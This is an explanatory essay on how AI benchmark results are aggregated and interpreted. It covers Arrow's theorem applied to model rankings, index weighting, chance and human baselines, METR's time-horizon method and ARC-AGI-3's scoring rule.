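In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found reversals like this in HELM's results on MMLU, a knowledge test, for 44 of its 57 subjects. For world history, they ranked 15 models by accuracy, time and length in bytes and then averaged the ranks, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had ranked above.

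### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining rankings is free of such faults. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks, with tasks in the role of voters and models in the role of candidates. It concerns any rule that takes each task's ranking of at least three models, and nothing else, and returns an overall ranking. One would like the rule to meet these conditions:

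- It works for every possible combination of rankings, and its result never goes round in a circle.
- If every task puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders those two. (This is "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which the mean win rate violates.)
- No single task always determines the result.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of them. Majority voting on each pair of models, for example, meets the third condition but can go round in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues found a case in MMLU's questions on formal logic:

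| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Rankings also ignore the size of each difference, so a difference of a sixth of a byte counts as much here as one of 25 percentage points in accuracy.

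Zhang and Hardt prove the theorem by showing that any rule that meets the first three conditions must break the fourth. They call a group of tasks decisive if, for any two models, the overall ranking puts one above the other whenever every task in the group does.

1. All the tasks together are decisive, by the second condition.
2. Suppose a group gets its way on one pair, X above Y, even when every other task has Y above X. Take a third model Z. Let the group's order be X, Y, Z, and let every other task put Y above both X and Z. Overall, X is above Y because the group gets its way, and Y is above Z because all the tasks agree, so X is above Z. Nothing was assumed about how the other tasks order X and Z. By the third condition, the group therefore always gets its way on X above Z. Repeating the argument extends this to every pair, so the group is decisive.
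3. Split a decisive group of two or more tasks into two parts. Let the first part's order be X, Y, Z, the second part's Z, X, Y, and that of all other tasks Y, Z, X. The whole group has X above Y, so the overall ranking does too. If Z ends up below X, the first part has got its way on X above Z against every other task, and by step 2 it is decisive. If not, Z is above Y, which only the second part supports, so the second part is decisive.
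4. Every decisive group of two or more tasks thus contains a smaller one. Continuing in this way leads to a single task that always decides.

The three orders in step 3 form the same circle as the formal logic results. The theorem guarantees that every rule will fail on some such pattern, but it doesn't show how often such patterns occur.

### Ways around the theorem

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021) explain in *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* that a rule that uses the scores can avoid it. They cite a 1976 proof by Keeney that averaging satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. A model's average depends only on its own scores, so C's scores can't change the order of A and B.

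This works only if all the judges use the same scale. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno studied a student paper competition in which the judges had written definitions of what each score meant. One judge gave a paper 8 out of 10 for its modelling and another gave it 4, yet both ranked it first among the papers they had read. Tests also differ in how strict they are. Scoring 50% on FrontierMath is much harder than scoring 50% on a school quiz. The Epoch index tries to correct for this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty.

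Gordienko and colleagues still use rankings but don't require a rule to work for every possible combination of them. The best-known pattern they consider is "single-peaked", which means the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. On MMLU's questions about human aging, for example, a later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and an earlier GPT-4 did best on length. All three metrics fit the pattern if the earlier GPT-4 is in the middle of the line. The earlier GPT-4 beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, so it wins by majority vote. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting on single-peaked rankings never produces a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that it meets Arrow's other conditions.

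They also looked for two other patterns that ensure majority voting gives a consistent ranking. In one, any set of models splits into two groups that no metric mixes in its ranking. In the other, no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models. They tested 3,486 combinations (83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics) on each of the 57 subjects. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held for every subject. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of the individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

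Those figures depend heavily on the choice of metrics. Four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differed only in details like how much extra text an answer could contain. With two of these and one efficiency metric, majority voting was consistent 99.9% of the time, but mostly because the two accuracy metrics outvoted the efficiency metric, which is close to the dictatorship that Arrow's fourth condition forbids. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the rate fell to 80.8%. Most of the sets also had only three to five models, and larger sets fitted the patterns less often.

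When majority voting gives no full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other. If there is none, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and let users choose from that group according to their priorities. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public machine learning collection, majority voting produced a full ranking for 40, an outright winner for another 21, and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

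A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) count one method as better than another only if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. They compared three algorithms for training neural networks on eight problems, by the quality reached in a fixed time and the time needed to reach a fixed quality. This gave one partial order for each problem, and they measured how typical each order was of the whole set. The least typical order came from training an older type of network on *War and Peace*, where the simplest algorithm beat its two more refined successors. A benchmark designer could drop that problem to concentrate on modern networks, or keep it for variety.

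By this standard, A, which scored 20 and 50, and B, which scored 40 and 25, are not comparable. The more criteria there are, the more often this happens. If two models were equally good and chance decided who won each of nine tests, one would beat the other on all nine only about once in 256 comparisons. Real models differ more consistently than that, but a partial order will usually not show which of several close competitors is best.

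An evaluator can also publish each result separately, which hides nothing but is hard to read when there are 200 results. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) show how to choose a smaller set of metrics that represents the whole. Under one of their definitions, a set is representative if, for every model and every cut-off (such as the top 1, 10 or 50), the share of chosen metrics that place the model above the cut-off is within ε of the share among all the metrics. They prove that on the order of log(m)/ε² metrics are enough for m models, however many metrics there were originally. Such a set also gives nearly the same results as the full one under any rule that awards points by position, including the mean win rate. However, it has the same biases as the full set, so if 150 of the 200 metrics concern mathematics, most of the chosen ones will too.

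### Diverse tasks make rankings unstable

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages, and it doesn't measure how serious the problem is for any particular benchmark. Zhang and Hardt tested both kinds of aggregate, using seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They measured how much the tasks in each benchmark disagree by

W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m)),

where n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. To get Σ, they add up each model's ranks over all the tasks, take the difference between each total and the average total, and sum the squares. W is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

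Zhang and Hardt tested the averages by making changes that should not matter. Replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones moves every model's score towards chance but keeps the models' expected order on that task the same. They searched for the mixture of such changes that would most disturb the overall ranking, usually keeping at least 1% of each task's answers intact.

| Benchmark | Diversity (W) | Pairs of models that could change order | Furthest that one model could move, as a share of the table |
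|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of fairly similar language tasks, while OpenLLM combines mathematics, science, common sense and other subjects. The correlation between a benchmark's diversity and its share of reordered pairs was 0.96. The comparison included an artificial benchmark at each extreme, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which probably helped raise the correlation.

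Replacing some of a task's answers with random ones effectively changes the task's weight. If a share α of the answers survives, the gaps between models on that task shrink to α times their former size, as if the task's weight had been multiplied by α. Allowing α to drop to 1% means that one task can count a hundred times as much as another, which few designers would consider. The results for milder changes are more worrying, because one of the 100 models on OpenLLM could move about 45 places even when at least half of each task's answers survived and so no task's weight fell by more than half. These were the top 100 of several thousand models, so many probably had similar scores.

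For the win-rate benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models that would most change the order of this leading group. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one leading model could move up or down by half the length of the group or more. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61, partly because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing scores to calculate W.

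Some of this instability is unavoidable. The order of M and N depended on the mix of short and long items, and benchmark designers can hide such differences only by leaving out the tasks that reveal them. But some of the disagreement between tasks comes from models' unequal practice on them. Giving every model the same training before the test made the rankings on 24 benchmarks agree much better, and it should also make scores that combine those benchmarks more stable.

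### Where the weights come from

HELM and the Artificial Analysis index set their weights in opposite ways. Within each of the HELM rankings that Zhang and Hardt studied, every task counts equally, so the choice of tasks determines the weights. HELM's accuracy ranking used 16 tasks, and its separate fairness and robustness rankings used 14 each. Keeping the rankings separate meant that readers did not have to accept a fixed trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

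Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its index on 27 October, with explicit weights.

| Category (25% each) | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (physics problems) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond (a refined Humanity's Last Exam) 10% |

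Because the index averages scores, the size of a lead counts, and adding a weak model can't reorder the leaders as it can with win rates. But a new version of the index can reorder them and change the gaps between them. With version 5, the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download) widened from 3 points to 12. A reader who missed the change of version might conclude that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

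The index's four equal weights are unlikely to match anyone's actual use of AI, although Artificial Analysis says that the index reflects how people use it today. Other aims also affect the weights. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond because models had saturated it, and gave more weight to hidden tests to make gaming harder. By version 5, tests with private items or answers made up 60% of the index. Like leaving writing jobs out of the Remote Labor Index, dropping a test that models already do well on helps to track progress but makes the total a poorer measure of how useful the models are.

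A weight is easiest to defend when it stands for something measurable. The firm with mostly short jobs could count its jobs and weight each kind by its share, or by that share multiplied by the value of a success. Readers of a public index don't share such figures, but its publisher could calculate the ranking under many plausible weightings and report which comparisons hold under all of them. For example, a model that leads in all four categories stays ahead under any weighting.

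The ranking at the top of version 5 might not pass that test. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 points to 57, while the new version cut the weight of GDP.pdf from 10% to 5%. If one model were 20 percentage points better on GDP.pdf and the two were level on whatever received the freed weight, that cut alone would have changed the gap between them by one point.

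## What a score is compared with

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but whether 58 is a good score depends on the baseline. Different baselines are useful for answering different questions.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Chance | Does the model know anything about the subject? |
| A simple program | Does the test require the ability it is meant to measure? |
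| An earlier model | Has there been progress? |
| Ordinary people | Can the model do what most people can do? |
| Experts | Could the model do a professional's work? |
| People assisted by AI | How much does the model help, and do people still add anything? |

### Chance and simple programs

Someone who guesses blindly on a test with four options per question will get about 25%. If s is the raw score and c is the score expected from guessing, then

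corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c).

On a test where blind guessing scores 25%, correcting for guessing turns a raw score of 40% into (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20%. The formula assumes that the model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. The raw score is then s = k + (1 − k)c, where c is the score expected from guessing, and solving for k gives the corrected score.

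The correction can make the difference between two models look much larger. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives MMLU scores of 32.4% for GPT-2 and 43.9% for GPT-3. GPT-3's raw score is about a third higher than GPT-2's, but its corrected score is about two and a half times as high (25.2% compared with 9.9%).

Correcting for chance also helps when tests have different numbers of options. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people questions about images, some with two options and some with the original two to five. On the same 192 items, people with unlimited viewing time scored 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original ones. Chance was 50% and about 25%, so the corrected scores are about 47% and 44%. Most of the 16-point drop came from fewer lucky guesses.

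Guesses are rarely blind, though. A model that always rules out two wrong answers out of four and guesses between the others gets about 50%, which the formula turns into 33%, although the model was never sure of an answer. The formula also doesn't account for patterns in the answer key. If "yes" is correct on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a program that always answers "yes" scores 70% without reading them.

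Running a simple program on the test can reveal such weaknesses. The ARC Prize Foundation ran random players on *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) for up to a million moves and required that none finish a level beyond the introductory one. It was harder to prevent success by programs that searched more purposefully. In a 2025 preview contest, a small neural network that learned which moves changed the screen won with 12.58% on three hidden games. At the full launch the following March, the best language model scored 0.5%. The games were different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but a low score for language models doesn't mean that every other program will do worse.

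### How test conditions change human scores

Human baselines depend on how the people were tested, which benchmark builders rarely describe. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks with questions about images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't give the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without such details, readers can't tell whether the human tests were careful.

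To find out how much the conditions matter, Kang and colleagues took 960 items from ten of these benchmarks and reduced each to two options. They varied how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first.

| Time to look at the image | Question shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
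| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models they tested, 13 beat the people in the first condition and only 6 beat those in the last. A claim of "superhuman vision" could therefore be right or wrong for seven of these models, depending on the condition under which people were tested, which most papers don't report.

Human scores also depend on the tools people are given. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6% in the best condition, probably because they saw each image at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in.

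Pay affects how hard people try. ARC-AGI-3's testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. A few rushed through the games and abandoned hard ones to try more easy ones, so the researchers excluded their sessions. This is sensible if the baseline is meant to show what people can do when they try, but it raises the baseline above the whole group's actual performance.

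The way evaluators combine the results can matter as much as the conditions. Suppose ten equally able people each have a 60% chance of solving any of 100 items. Their average will be about 60%, and the best of them will score about 68% by luck alone. If an item counts as solved when any of the ten solves it, the "human" score is over 99.9%. A model that scores 65% beats only the first of these figures. This is one reason McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to justify using an unusual human statistic, as well as to report who took part and under what conditions.

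### Ordinary people or experts

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing an AI system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The people and the system would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The tasks would cover ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, the system's score would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

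A percentile means the same thing for every faculty, even if the raw scores use different units. But it depends on how much people differ. If nearly everyone guesses at graduate physics questions, a model that does slightly better than chance can rank near the top. If nearly everyone scores between 95% and 99% on an easy visual puzzle, a model that scores 94% ranks at the bottom. The top of the scale is also hard to measure, since the 99th percentile in a sample of 200 people depends on the scores of about two of them.

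Burnell and colleagues think a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings. This standard is higher than typical human performance. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Because they are related, more people would, but still far fewer than half.

A representative sample of people is a good baseline for claims about general human ability, but not for deciding whether a model can replace an accountant or help to make a weapon, because most people can do neither. This is why GDPval compares each output with the work of a professional. Burnell and colleagues accept that their profiles can't replace tests of the work a system will do. But a model that falls short of specialists in law, chemistry and programming in their own fields may still know more about the three fields together than any one of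 those specialists.

"Expert" also covers a wide range of people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared skilled contractors with the programmers who maintained METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. AI agents did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times.

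### How METR's time horizon works

METR uses human performance as its unit of measurement. Kwa and colleagues timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience on software and research tasks that took between a second and 30 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then tried every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. The chance of success on a task of length t follows the curve

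p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h and β are fitted separately for each model. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80% this is h · (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 0.87, the curve predicts the following.

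| Human time | 24 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with Kwa and colleagues' finding that it was four to six times shorter. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

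A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually work much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, not its chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

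METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and estimated the others. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new suite, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

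### How reliable the human times are

In March 2026 METR examined how much the results depended on its choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon, about 12 hours, and its estimate was the most sensitive to those choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting for noise in the task lengths | About 30% lower for the best models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
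| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |

Measurements of how long tasks take humans are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates of task length fall within a factor of four. For the tasks listed as longest, the listed length is more likely to be too high than too low, so a model that solves them looks more capable than it is.

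The public tasks made a difference mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on RE-Bench, which contributes only five of them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The drop may just reflect how much a few tasks can affect the result.

A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results on easy tasks improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks, where there are few results to constrain the fit.

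Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. People made 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original suite, and METR set task lengths using only the 286 that succeeded. METR (2026) explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but someone who gives up after five hours also shows that the task can take longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

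The rate of progress is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave harder tasks to better programmers, those tasks would look too short compared with easier ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this with the public data.

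A different objection is that METR compares models with a fixed success rate that people may not reach either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits the same kind of curve to the human attempts and finds the task length at which the human and model curves cross. If M stands for the model and H for the humans, the crossing is at

log t = (β_M log h_M − β_H log h_H) / (β_M − β_H).

By this measure, GPT-5's horizon was 4.5 hours, about twice its ordinary one. However, the result becomes extremely large when the two slopes are nearly equal. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, this falls to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people are assumed to do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The figure isn't usable, but the objection has some merit, since METR's own testers had an estimated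 success rate of only 22% on 16-hour tasks.

By early 2026 the strongest models could do most of the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could change an estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR might not find anyone to do it.

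### What human time leaves out

Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on tidy and messy ones. If a suite contains mostly tidy tasks at each length, the horizons measured on it will be longer than the models' horizons on ordinary work.

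The subject matters even more. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. In some fields, the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This is reasonable because a horizon would mean little there, but it means the similar trends METR found across fields come only from fields where the method works.

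Even within METR's suite, human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

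These differences in difficulty make high reliability especially hard to measure. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because the hard tasks at each length lower a model's reliability more than the easy ones raise it. METR's correction for noisy task lengths would instead make the horizons somewhat longer. The two analyses address different problems, and until someone models both together, an 80% horizon is an uncertain measure of what a model can do reliably.

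Some researchers propose measuring a task by the combined cost of the human and AI labour it takes. If an expert at $100 an hour needs eight hours and $40 worth of AI, the task costs $840. An expert's hour then counts for more than a beginner's, and teams are easy to include. People can also work as they normally would, which matters because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a trial of how much AI speeds up developers. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, so the results probably understated the benefit.

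The cost of a task can change as AI improves, even if the task itself doesn't. If better AI lets the same expert finish in two hours with $60 of AI, the task now costs $260. An evaluator would have to fix the costs at a particular date, or keep separate sets of tasks for different dates. Cost also might not predict difficulty any better than time does. OpenAI found that the prices paid for freelance software jobs didn't correlate with how often a model could do them, though a price is only a rough guide to the labour involved.

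### ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 also builds human performance into its score, but it counts moves instead of hours. A model's thinking and tool use are free. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of moves among first-time players who finished it. (With an even number of players, it is the larger of the two middle values.) A model that finishes in a moves scores

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

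and one that doesn't finish scores zero. This is the version that *VISTA* (2026) gives for the official scorer. The benchmark's own paper prints a formula that applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 1.32, although its text puts the limit at 1.15.

Level 1 of a game has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed. In a game with five levels the weights add up to 15, so a model that finishes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

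Squaring increases the penalty for extra moves. A model that finishes every level in twice the human number of moves scores 25%, while one that finishes only the first three of five levels at the human pace scores 40%. ARC Prize chose squaring to penalise trial and error. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of games or levels that a model can finish.

The cap also leaves little room to show superhuman play. A model reaches it on a level with about 7% fewer moves than the human baseline, and the whole game can't score more than 100%. A critic writing as momom2 objects that the rule punishes anything below human level and hides anything above it. Because a level can score up to 115%, a model can make up for a weak level and score 100% on the game without matching people on every level. For example, a model that scores 80% on the third of five levels and 115% on the others averages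 108%, which counts as 100%.

A typical person wouldn't score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) finished the whole game. Only two people finished each of the two hardest games, so the baseline for the final level of those games is set by the slower of the two. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve all the games means that at least two people solved each one. At launch, ARC Prize was therefore comparing the combined successes of many people ("100%") with the score of a single model (under 1%). The models of that time were still clearly worse at the games than most people, but by less than the difference between these two figures.

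Until April 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best player. ARC Prize changed it to the median player because a lucky early choice could give one player a result that skill alone couldn't match. It raised the cap from 1 to 1.15 at the same time. Together, the changes added about half a percentage point to scores. The choice of baseline can matter far more for models near the human level. If the second-best player needs 20% fewer moves than the median player, a model that matches the median scores 100% under the new rule and 64% under the old one.

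### When models pass the experts

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so a better model could not score higher in the same setup. One way to extend the scale is to compare models with the best possible result. ARC Prize has estimated the fewest moves that someone who already knows a game would need to finish it. A first-time player also has to explore, so even an excellent one will usually need more moves than that. But no such optimum is available for a legal brief or a research plan.

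Ranking models against each other still shows progress at this stage, but not whether the best one is good enough for a particular job.

Unsolved problems set a different standard, because a model that solves one has done something no person had managed. But they are awkward to use as a benchmark. Once a solution is public, later models may have seen it, so evaluators need to test several models at once to compare them fairly. Evaluators also learn little from a failure, since the problem may be only slightly too hard or far too hard.

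For work without a clear right answer, experts can judge whether the result is useful to them. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts are still a demanding baseline on tasks like these, even though models have outperformed them on many tests with exact answers.

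Experts judge work less reliably as it gets better, because they may not recognise an idea that is beyond them. Lee points out that employers already struggle to assess people's performance on long projects with changing goals. When a researcher chooses a new direction, for example, it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.
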